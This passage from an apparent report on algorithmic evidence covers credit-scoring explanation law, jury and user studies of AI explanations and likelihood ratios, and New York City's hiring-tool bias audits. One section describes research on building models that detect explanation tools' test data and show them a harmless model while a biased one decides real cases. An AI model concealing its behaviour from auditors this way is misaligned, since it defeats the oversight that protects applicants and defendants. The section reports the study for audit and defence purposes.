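The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME measures how the score changes for people like the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. The danger is that an expert witness will present one ranking as *the* reasons for a decision, or that a company will try all six methods and disclose the most convenient result. Practitioners have no agreed way to choose. When Krishna and colleagues showed them conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite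 method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give matching explanations of them. This could spare engineers some confusion, but the agreement would be weaker evidence, because two methods do not corroborate each other if a developer has trained the model to make them match.

### Hiding discrimination from an explanation method

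A company can also design a model to mislead the methods. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificial data, which often looks unlike the data of any real person. They built their deceptive models from three parts:

1. A biased model makes its decisions using only a sensitive factor, such as race.
2. A harmless model uses only an irrelevant factor.
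3. A detector guesses whether each set of data is real or artificial, and sends real people to the biased model and artificial ones to the harmless model.

LIME and SHAP then mostly test the harmless model, while the biased one makes the decisions about real people. The table shows how often the irrelevant factor replaced the sensitive one as the most important in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP matched the decision of the original biased model.

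| Dataset | Sensitive factor | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME without changing the decisions. The models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the biased originals.

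The researchers set out to deceive the methods, so the experiment doesn't show how often real lenders do this. The deception also has an obvious weakness, because the model still discriminates against real people. The COMPAS model that fooled LIME sorted defendants entirely by race, so anyone who counted its decisions by race would have noticed at once.

Researchers are still looking for defences against this attack, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt. But a company that can choose the explanation method and the baseline doesn't need a deceptive model to get a flattering explanation.

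### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. Engineers debugging their own model want to find its faults, and several imperfect explanations may help them. A bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that the customer cannot use against it. The bank chooses the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and the model, and each choice can change the explanation. In one of the researchers' tests, two models gave the same diabetes prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP explained their predictions differently even for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

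In their view, an outside examiner cannot solve this by finding the correct explanation, because a complicated model's decision has no single true reason. The examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour only by running the model. An examiner who can do that would do better to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates for men and women.

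That is good advice for a regulator, which can demand access, but it would not have helped CK, who had one refusal and no model to test. Testing thousands of decisions might reveal that an agency treats women unfairly, but not that it had the wrong address for her. An explanation that lists her data and their effects lets her start checking the decision, even if it is incomplete. It also commits the company to statements that an authority can check later. For example, the agency claimed that CK had very good credit, which contradicted the refusal and gave the Vienna court reason to doubt the agency's account.

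Regulators could also prescribe the method, its settings and the reference group instead of leaving these choices to companies. A common rule can be useful even if, as Bordt and colleagues would object, no choice is uniquely correct. Accounting standards, for instance, limit how a company may value its inventory, although several methods would be reasonable. A lender might still pick a model that looks good under the prescribed method, so the regulator would also have to test the lender's decisions.

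The Court wants to know what the company actually did, and neither SHAP nor LIME is enough on its own to show this. LIME describes a simplified substitute for the model, and SHAP averages over combinations of data that may not match any real person. A fixed table of counterfactuals would come closer. For every factor, the company would report the score the applicant would have received with the next better value and the next worse one. The company could not leave out an inconvenient factor, and an authority could check each entry by running the model. The table would miss effects that appear only when two factors change together, so the authority should be able to ask for further combinations.

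Lenders could also avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation, although Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well such models work when the company is uncooperative. Even a perfect explanation would show how a model reached its score but not whether the score predicts who will pay.

### How courts and regulators have applied the judgment

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for financial services in a letter that credit agencies now had to meet a high standard. A general description of their methods would probably not be enough, and each answer had to address the individual case. Agencies that relied on trade secrecy might have to show the authority the secret material, and those that failed to explain or cooperate could be fined.

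In May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another credit agency. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency had denied making automated decisions. It had also earlier claimed to have no specific scores for the person, but scores it had sent to other companies came to light only during the court proceedings. The agency claimed trade secrecy as well, but despite repeated requests, it did not specify which information was secret or give it to the court to assess. The court rejected the trade secrecy claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide an explanation.

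In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the fine was imposed because the company did not adequately explain the refusals when those customers asked. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures.

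The most detailed application so far concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. In 2018 a bank refused someone a €5,000 loan after SCHUFA supplied a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". SCHUFA gave the applicant only general information about its scoring. In late 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden held that this was not enough and ordered the state's data protection authority to act. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, summarises the court's standard as an individual account of the procedure and principles that SCHUFA actually applied.

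PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in that account SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the score, say how changes in the data would alter it, and explain why the factors help predict whether someone will pay. The last requirement is useful because it addresses the quality of the score, which SHAP and LIME do not. But the court let SCHUFA keep its formula and statistical comparison groups secret. A ranking can change with the baseline, as the SHAP example shows, so the applicant cannot check it without knowing what SCHUFA compared her data with. The data protection authority would have to check the ranking for her.

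The right to such an explanation also depends on whether the score counts as an automated decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in the same SCHUFA case that it does if a lender relies heavily on the score. German courts disagree about how to apply this ruling. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive, while appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich require specific proof that it decided the individual case. A consumer will struggle to provide that proof because the lender has the records of how it made the decision.

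Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question in June 2026. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that, at the hearing, the judges leaned towards a narrower right. Their preliminary view was that calculating a score is not necessarily an automated decision. They scheduled a ruling for 21 October 2026.

SCHUFA plans to replace its current standard score by the end of 2028. The new system, which it announced in 2025, uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 and has a published number of points for each. Consumers will be able to add up their own scores and find mistakes without asking for an explanation, but they will still need SCHUFA's validation results to judge whether the points reflect real differences in risk.

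## Experiments on what non-experts understand

SCHUFA's published points table will help consumers only if people who can see how a model works can find its mistakes. Experiments testing that assumption have had mixed results. In one group of experiments, people who made decisions with an AI system's advice often accepted too much of it. In another, mock jurors who heard forensic probabilities often gave strong evidence far too little weight.

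### Seeing inside a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some participants also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

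Participants who saw the two-factor formula were best at anticipating the price the model would give. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-factor model with its formula hidden, although most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers then showed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for the odd layout, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This happened in both the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and the second, with 750.

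This was probably because the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The message contained no new facts, since the number of rooms was already on the screen.

This is a reason to be careful about what jurors see, but it doesn't justify keeping a formula from the other side. The researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. An opposing expert could find a weakness the same way and show the jury only the case where the model fails.

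### Charts that specialists misread

Training helps less than one might expect. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used charts from SHAP, which divides a model's score among the factors behind it. Others used a generalised additive model (GAM), simple enough for a chart to show each factor's effect directly.

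The researchers had planted six problems. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt as a find. Only four participants noticed the problem with age. One saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

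Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, and 55% did not understand it at all. A court would probably see this kind of chart, because it explains one decision.

The researchers rearranged the names on some of the charts shown to about half of the respondents, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. People with more experience read the charts better and were more cautious about using the model. GAM charts were easier to read than SHAP charts, which supports Garrett and Rudin's case for simpler models.

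The survey participants saw prepared results and could not explore the data, so they may have done worse than they would at work. Even so, a court shouldn't assume that an expert who regularly uses SHAP can explain its numbers. A lawyer can check by asking the witness what one unit on the chart's axis represents.

### Explanations of wrong answers

If people can't judge an explanation, it may simply make an answer more persuasive. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that the two together might do better than either alone.

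On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 89% without one.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for whichever answer the AI recommended, including the wrong ones. A chatbot that fluently defends its mistake may have a similar effect.

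Making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce this overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

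| What participants saw | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion after answering, waiting or clicking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The delay helped, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. On the stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not significant.

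A judge sitting alone could try something similar by writing down a provisional view of the other evidence before looking at an AI system's score. This is harder with jurors, who hear evidence in the order the lawyers choose.

### Showing the system's confidence

These experiments give only limited support to the idea that a confidence figure helps people know when to be sceptical. In *To Trust or to Think*, some participants saw the AI's confidence, whenever it was low, alongside the explanation. They did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to everyone who received a recommendation, so their experiment cannot separate the benefit of the confidence figure from that of the recommendation.

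The confidence figure also has to match how often the system is correct. If a system reports 63% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 63 should be correct. The neural network that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews did not meet this standard, so they adjusted its confidence scores before showing them to anyone. A lawyer can ask whether the supplier of an AI system has checked this, and on what kind of cases.

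The warning about the three-bathroom apartment worked better than either confidence display, perhaps because people learned from it what was unusual about the case in front of them. A similar warning about a facial-recognition match might be that the photograph is darker than any in the validation study. The apartment experiment involved a different task, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### How much weight people give a likelihood ratio

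A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. Researchers can measure how much weight people give it by asking for their odds before and after they hear it. Suppose a mock juror first puts the odds that the suspect left a trace at 1 to 4, and afterwards at 2 to 1. The odds have risen eightfold, so the juror has treated the evidence as if its ratio were 8. If the expert had reported a ratio of 1,000, the odds should have risen to 250 to 1.

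*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers on how people understand these ratios. In nearly all the experiments where the weight people gave the evidence could be calculated, it was less than it should have been. A ratio of 1 million should multiply a person's odds by 1 million, but the median increase was often less than tenfold. It made little difference whether the expert gave a likelihood ratio, a phrase such as "extremely strong support" or the probability that a random person would match.

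Participants also responded poorly to differences between ratios. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect. Ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect, but it was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into "low" and "high", with a boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) report in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* that participants in an earlier fingerprint study gave similar answers for ratios from 10 to 100,000, which does not fit this hypothesis well.

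Some of the apparent undervaluing comes from how researchers ask the question. Someone who can answer only in whole percentages from 1 to 99 cannot express an increase in the odds of more than 9,801 times, however well they understand the evidence. In seven of the 17 papers, researchers asked about guilt instead of the source of the trace, and a juror may reasonably think that the suspect left the DNA but did not commit the crime.

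Discounting a very large ratio can also be sensible. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio affect perceivers' sensitivity...?*, point out that a likelihood ratio gives no information about false positives caused by contamination or mislabelled samples. Suppose the reported ratio is 1 million, but such mistakes falsely link an innocent person to a sample once in 1,000 cases. The effective ratio is then only about 1,000, because the laboratory's mistakes are far more common than a chance match.

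The same reasoning would justify an effective ratio of 10 only if the laboratory falsely matched one innocent person in ten. Few participants could have had good reason to assume an error rate that high, so laboratory error probably explains only part of the gap. Experts could report the laboratory's error rate alongside the ratio or, better, include the chance of error in the calculation.

The way a number is stated also affects how people interpret it. In a 2001 experiment by Jonathan Koehler, which Rogers and Vanderplas summarise, people were more likely to believe that a suspect had left the DNA if they heard the chance of a match as a probability than if they heard it as a frequency. When asked how many people in a population of 500,000 would match, 60.7% of those who heard a frequency answered correctly, compared with 42.1% of those who heard a probability. People may realise more readily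 from "1 in 1,000" than from "0.1%" that about 500 others would match. Jurors might therefore respond differently to the firearms error rate in the Ames study depending on whether they hear it as 1.5% or 1 in 66.

### When weak support counts against the side offering it

Forensic scientists often translate likelihood ratios into words. Morrison and colleagues describe an example scale on which "moderate support" covers ratios from 10 to 100 and "very strong support" covers those from 10,000 to 1 million. These phrases obscure large differences between ratios, and other scales use different words for the same numbers.

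Describing evidence in words can even reverse its effect on jurors. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, ran two experiments with students and online participants. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, describes the main result. When mock jurors heard a ratio of 4.5 in the prosecution's favour, they became slightly more convinced of the defendant's guilt, as they should have. When they heard the same evidence described as "weak or limited", they became less convinced. Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect.

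In a second study, Martire's group gave 404 people a summary of a burglary trial and varied how the expert expressed the evidence. Morrison and colleagues report how often participants took weak evidence for one side as support for the other.

| How the expert presented the evidence | Participants who showed the weak evidence effect |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
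| Words, with the whole scale and its numbers | 32% |
| A numerical likelihood ratio | 13% |

One possible explanation is that people expect a prosecutor to bring good evidence, so they treat "weak support" as a sign that the prosecution has nothing better. That can be a reasonable inference about the whole case, but the expert meant to describe only one test. In the 2013 experiments, the effect did not appear when the weak evidence favoured the defence.

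The finding matters because much AI evidence is weak. If an expert writes that the logs give "limited support" for the claim that a hidden instruction misled an AI agent, readers may conclude that no such instruction existed. Including the number, or at least the whole scale, would make that mistake less likely.

### Mistaking the ratio for the odds of guilt

When experts give a likelihood ratio as a number, people may mistake it for the odds that the suspect is the source, as two New Jersey courts did. This error is often called the prosecutor's fallacy.

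Estimates of how often people commit the fallacy vary widely. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, presented DNA and shoeprint evidence to 541 people and asked them to judge written interpretations of it. According to Morrison and colleagues, 86% of those who saw a likelihood ratio accepted at least one fallacious interpretation, compared with 26% of those who saw a verbal phrase. In a later study that asked a similar question, however, 84% of people who saw verbal phrases accepted the fallacy.

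Participants may simply have agreed with a sentence that resembled the one they had just read. When researchers instead asked participants for the odds before and after the evidence, between 2% and 17% gave answers that matched the fallacy. That method is closer to what a juror does, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how often jurors would make the mistake unprompted. The higher figures still matter because a lawyer may state the fallacy in a closing speech, and many jurors might then accept it.

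Professionals also make these errors. In a 1998 study in the same review, criminal justice professionals who read excerpts from real court transcripts accepted the fallacious statements 15% of the time on average. Forensic science students did so 32% of the time, and students of forensic medicine 69%.

### An algorithm in a mock trial

Few of these experiments involved an algorithm's output in a criminal case. Rogers and Vanderplas studied testimony about one such algorithm, which compares the marks on two bullets and gives a match score between 0 and 1. They analysed responses from 569 people who read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence against the defendant was a bullet comparison. The firearms examiner reported a match, no match or an inconclusive result. Some participants also read that the algorithm agreed with the examiner, and some saw pictures and charts.

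The examiner's conclusion mattered most. When the examiner reported a match, 62% of participants would have convicted Cole, compared with 7% when the examiner reported an inconclusive result and 5% when the examiner reported that the bullets did not match. Adding the algorithm or the pictures had no detectable effect on how reliable, credible or scientific people found the evidence.

The algorithm might still have an effect in a real trial. In every condition, nearly everyone rated the evidence highly, and 89% gave the examiner's comparison one of the top two reliability ratings, so the algorithm could hardly have raised those ratings. Rogers and Vanderplas compare the problem to an exam with an average mark of 95, which cannot separate good students from excellent ones.

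In the experiment, participants who saw the match score of 0.989 and those who didn't gave much the same probabilities that the gun fired the bullet and that Cole was guilty. This gives some reassurance that jurors won't mistake the score for a 98.9% probability of either. Many participants also recognised that a match tied the gun to the crime but didn't necessarily tie Cole to it.

Participants felt less sure that they understood the algorithm than the examiner's method. Of the 259 people who read about the algorithm, 99 said they understood everything about the examiner's method and 65 said the same of the algorithm's. But they rated the evidence as highly as the other participants did. An expert's wording may not matter much either. Springer, a research assistant at the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, reports a study in which the language an expert used to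 express a match had little effect on mock jurors.

### Does abstraction conceal uncertainty?

Abstraction can conceal uncertainty in three ways: the expert may leave it out, the fact-finder may see it but ignore it, or the fact-finder may misread it. All three happen, and each needs a different remedy.

The best evidence that experts leave out uncertainty comes from real cases, such as the description of Horizon as "robust". The experiments add little because they seldom compared a full statement with one that lacked an error rate. Rogers and Vanderplas, for example, did not vary whether their mock jurors heard an error rate.

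The apartment experiments show people overlooking information in front of them, and the data scientists who noticed the jump at age 38 but didn't question it made a similar mistake. It is harder to tell whether mock jurors ignore the size of a likelihood ratio. A juror who responds the same way to ratios of 5,500 and 550,000 may not have taken in the difference, or may think the risk of a laboratory mistake makes it unimportant.

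The experiments most strongly support the explanation that people misread the evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to hear either "weak or limited" support or the equivalent number, and the two groups changed their views in opposite directions. Doubts about the laboratory cannot explain this difference, because both groups had the same reason to doubt it. Most people in Kaur and colleagues' survey also could not say what a chart's score meant.

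Requiring experts to disclose uncertainty is therefore necessary but not enough. Disclosure gives the other side something to challenge, but a judge or juror may still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate statement.

### Online participants and real fact-finders

Most of these people took part in conditions very unlike those in a courtroom. Participants in the bullet experiment typically spent about 18 minutes reading a transcript, for $8.40. They heard no other evidence, did not go through jury selection and never discussed the case with anyone. Rogers and Vanderplas suspect that some did not realise which side had called each witness, or when cross-examination had begun. Real jurors would probably pay more attention, but they would also have days of other evidence to remember.

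Deliberation could correct mistakes if one juror understands the statistics and can explain them. In a 2025 experiment by William Thompson and colleagues, which Morrison and colleagues discuss, only about 3% of participants used a likelihood ratio correctly, even after an expert had explained it on video. (This figure excludes participants who started from even odds, because for them the prosecutor's fallacy gives the correct answer.) At that rate, a randomly chosen jury of twelve would have about a 31% chance of including at least one such person, who would then have to persuade the others. A jury can, however, reach a sound verdict without an exact calculation.

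Comparisons between groups are likely to carry over to real trials better than the percentages. Real jurors may show the weak evidence effect much less often than 64% of the time. But participants were randomly assigned to see words or numbers, so the wording probably caused the difference between the groups. That gives a court a reason to prefer numbers even if most jurors would not misread words.

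In their experiments on AI advice, Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to learn when to distrust the AI. Jurors decide one case and usually never find out whether they were correct. Overreliance on AI could therefore be worse in court, although opposing lawyers may offset this by attacking the evidence.

Judges and regulators also differ, because they often have more time, give written reasons and see similar evidence repeatedly. None of the four studies of AI advice and explanations was designed to test them. The mistakes of data scientists and criminal justice professionals suggest that experience reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Repeating an online experiment with the people who decide cases would be a good way to check. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), a study of forensic testimony,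 came close to this by pairing an online experiment with a realistic trial simulation that used jurors or people eligible for jury service.

### Instructions and opposing experts

Courts usually rely on the judge's instructions and the other side's expert to correct misunderstandings. General lessons in statistics have not worked well so far. In Thompson's 2025 experiment, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation of likelihood ratios used them correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear one. Among those who heard the explanation, 13% committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17% of those who did not. Thompson and colleagues did not consider either difference convincing evidence that the explanation helped. In an older study, a chart showing how to update odds did not reduce the fallacy.

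Help aimed at a specific mistake has worked better. Showing people the whole verbal scale halved the weak evidence effect, and a short warning about an unusual apartment led people to correct the model more. A judge could similarly tell jurors that "weak support for the prosecution" still favours the prosecution, if only slightly. Researchers could easily test that instruction on mock jurors before any court adopted it.

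Rogers and Vanderplas recommend that future experiments include judges' instructions and a tougher cross-examination that covers error rates and examples of wrongful convictions. They expect these changes to make mock jurors less uniformly impressed by the examiner, but they have not tested this. A good cross-examination should make people doubt weak evidence more than strong evidence, so lower ratings would not in themselves be an improvement. An experiment would have to include both weak and strong evidence to test for that difference.

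An opposing expert should be most useful when a summary leaves out results, because someone with the full results can tell the jury what is missing. The expert could also point out what is unusual about the case, as the warning about the apartment did, but that requires access to the records. An opposing expert may be less able to correct misreadings, since a second explanation of likelihood ratios could fail as the first one did. Jurors who hear two experts disagree may also ignore both, even when one is clearly right.

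## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of the hiring software they use. Job applicants must interpret these audits without the help jurors get from hearing lawyers argue about what a number means. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly enforces consumer law, is responsible for enforcement.

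### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort people applying for a job or promotion, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, software does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

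An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias every year;
- post a summary of the results on its website;
- notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. The employer has these duties even if it bought the tool from a vendor. The employer also decides whether the law applies. Two companies can use the same program, but only one will need an audit if the other gives more weight to its interviews.

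Anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool cannot audit it. Auditors also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, during the audit. But according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department does not approve auditors, so an employer or vendor can choose and pay its own. In Murrie's experiment, forensic experts' scores shifted towards the side they thought had hired them. A fixed formula leaves auditors less room to shift results in this way, although they still make choices about the data.

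### Calculating the impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 10 of 40 applicants from one group and 30 of 80 from another, the rates are 25% and 37.5%, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.67.

Employers usually compare this figure with the four-fifths guideline. Under this rule of thumb from federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, though it does not prove discrimination. A ratio of 0.67 is well below that threshold, but it would have been exactly 0.8 if the tool had selected two more people from the first group.

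A 95% interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. The usual method calculates the interval from the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error here is √(1/10 − 1/40 + 1/30 − 1/80), or about 0.31. Going 1.96 standard errors above and below the logarithm and converting back gives a range from 0.36 to 1.22. The data are therefore compatible with a severe disparity, no disparity, or a small advantage for the first group.

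| First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 30 of 80 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 1.22 |
| 100 of 400 | 300 of 800 | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.81 |
| 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but only the second is good evidence of a disparity. The third row passes the guideline even though the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

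Comparing every group with the most selected one also pushes ratios down, because chance tends to raise the top group's observed rate. If ten groups of 40 people all had a true selection rate of 30%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 41%. An average group would then have a ratio of about 0.7, even though the true rates were equal.

The city requires auditors to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group. It does not require a confidence interval, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate one from those figures.

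### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would give every large group a ratio close to 1. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls the ratio "both limited and misleading" when it is used as the only test of fairness.

The ratio does not show why a tool rejected someone, either. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, therefore also checks whether a decision changes when only the applicant's name is changed.

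When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose half of each of two equally large groups scores above the median, but 15% of one group and 5% of the other score in the top tenth. The published ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.33.

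The data may also come mostly from other companies. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before, and the other companies may have been filling different kinds of job. For example, an employer's tool might select 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.5. If the employer joins a pool in which the tool selected 4,000 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men, the published ratio will be almost exactly 1.

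Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing very unreliable figures, but it mostly affects Indigenous applicants. The summary must still give the excluded group's size and selection rate.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits in *Auditing the Audits* and found that 83% lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how much these applicants could change each ratio. If 20 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the group of 40 in the first example, its selection rate could be anywhere from 10 in 60 to 30 in 60, and its ratio anywhere from 0.44 to 1.33. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing information resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

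When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standards for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool.

Even with perfect data, it may be unclear whether the ratio describes the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify which to audit.

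### How many employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

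These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer that posted no audit might not use a hiring tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students could also have missed notices that employers sent by email.

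In the published audits, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the 0.8 guideline, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published ratios may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The study could not prove this, and the tools in the published audits may have been fair.

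Gerchick and colleagues collected audits until November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the gap between this figure and 9 in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 5% of ratios were below 0.8 and each audit contained 15 independent ratios, about 54% of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8. A company's claim that 95% of the ratios pass and a critic's claim that most audits contain a failure would then both be true.

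### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

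Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, conducts these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations the Comptroller found concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has yet fully investigated these potential violations, so they do not prove that DCWP missed 16 breaches. But such a large difference between the Comptroller's count and DCWP's suggests that DCWP's checks were superficial.

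All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review could show how many employers had ignored the law. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little checking of employers that had not published audits.

### What the agency lacked

DCWP acknowledged its limited technical expertise, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The agency had arranged for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation but seldom used it. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook for the 32 reviews.

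Many faults in the audits take no technical training to spot. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which employers must publish. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. DCWP would need a specialist for harder questions, such as whether pooled data hide a disparity at one employer.

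The department also had little access to employers' records, though this was partly its own choice. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it, which an investigator can't learn from a website. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could act on its own initiative and rarely did. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas.

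DCWP received very few complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Better routing would only partly solve the problem, because DCWP asks people for the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer never disclosed the tool is unlikely to know any of this.

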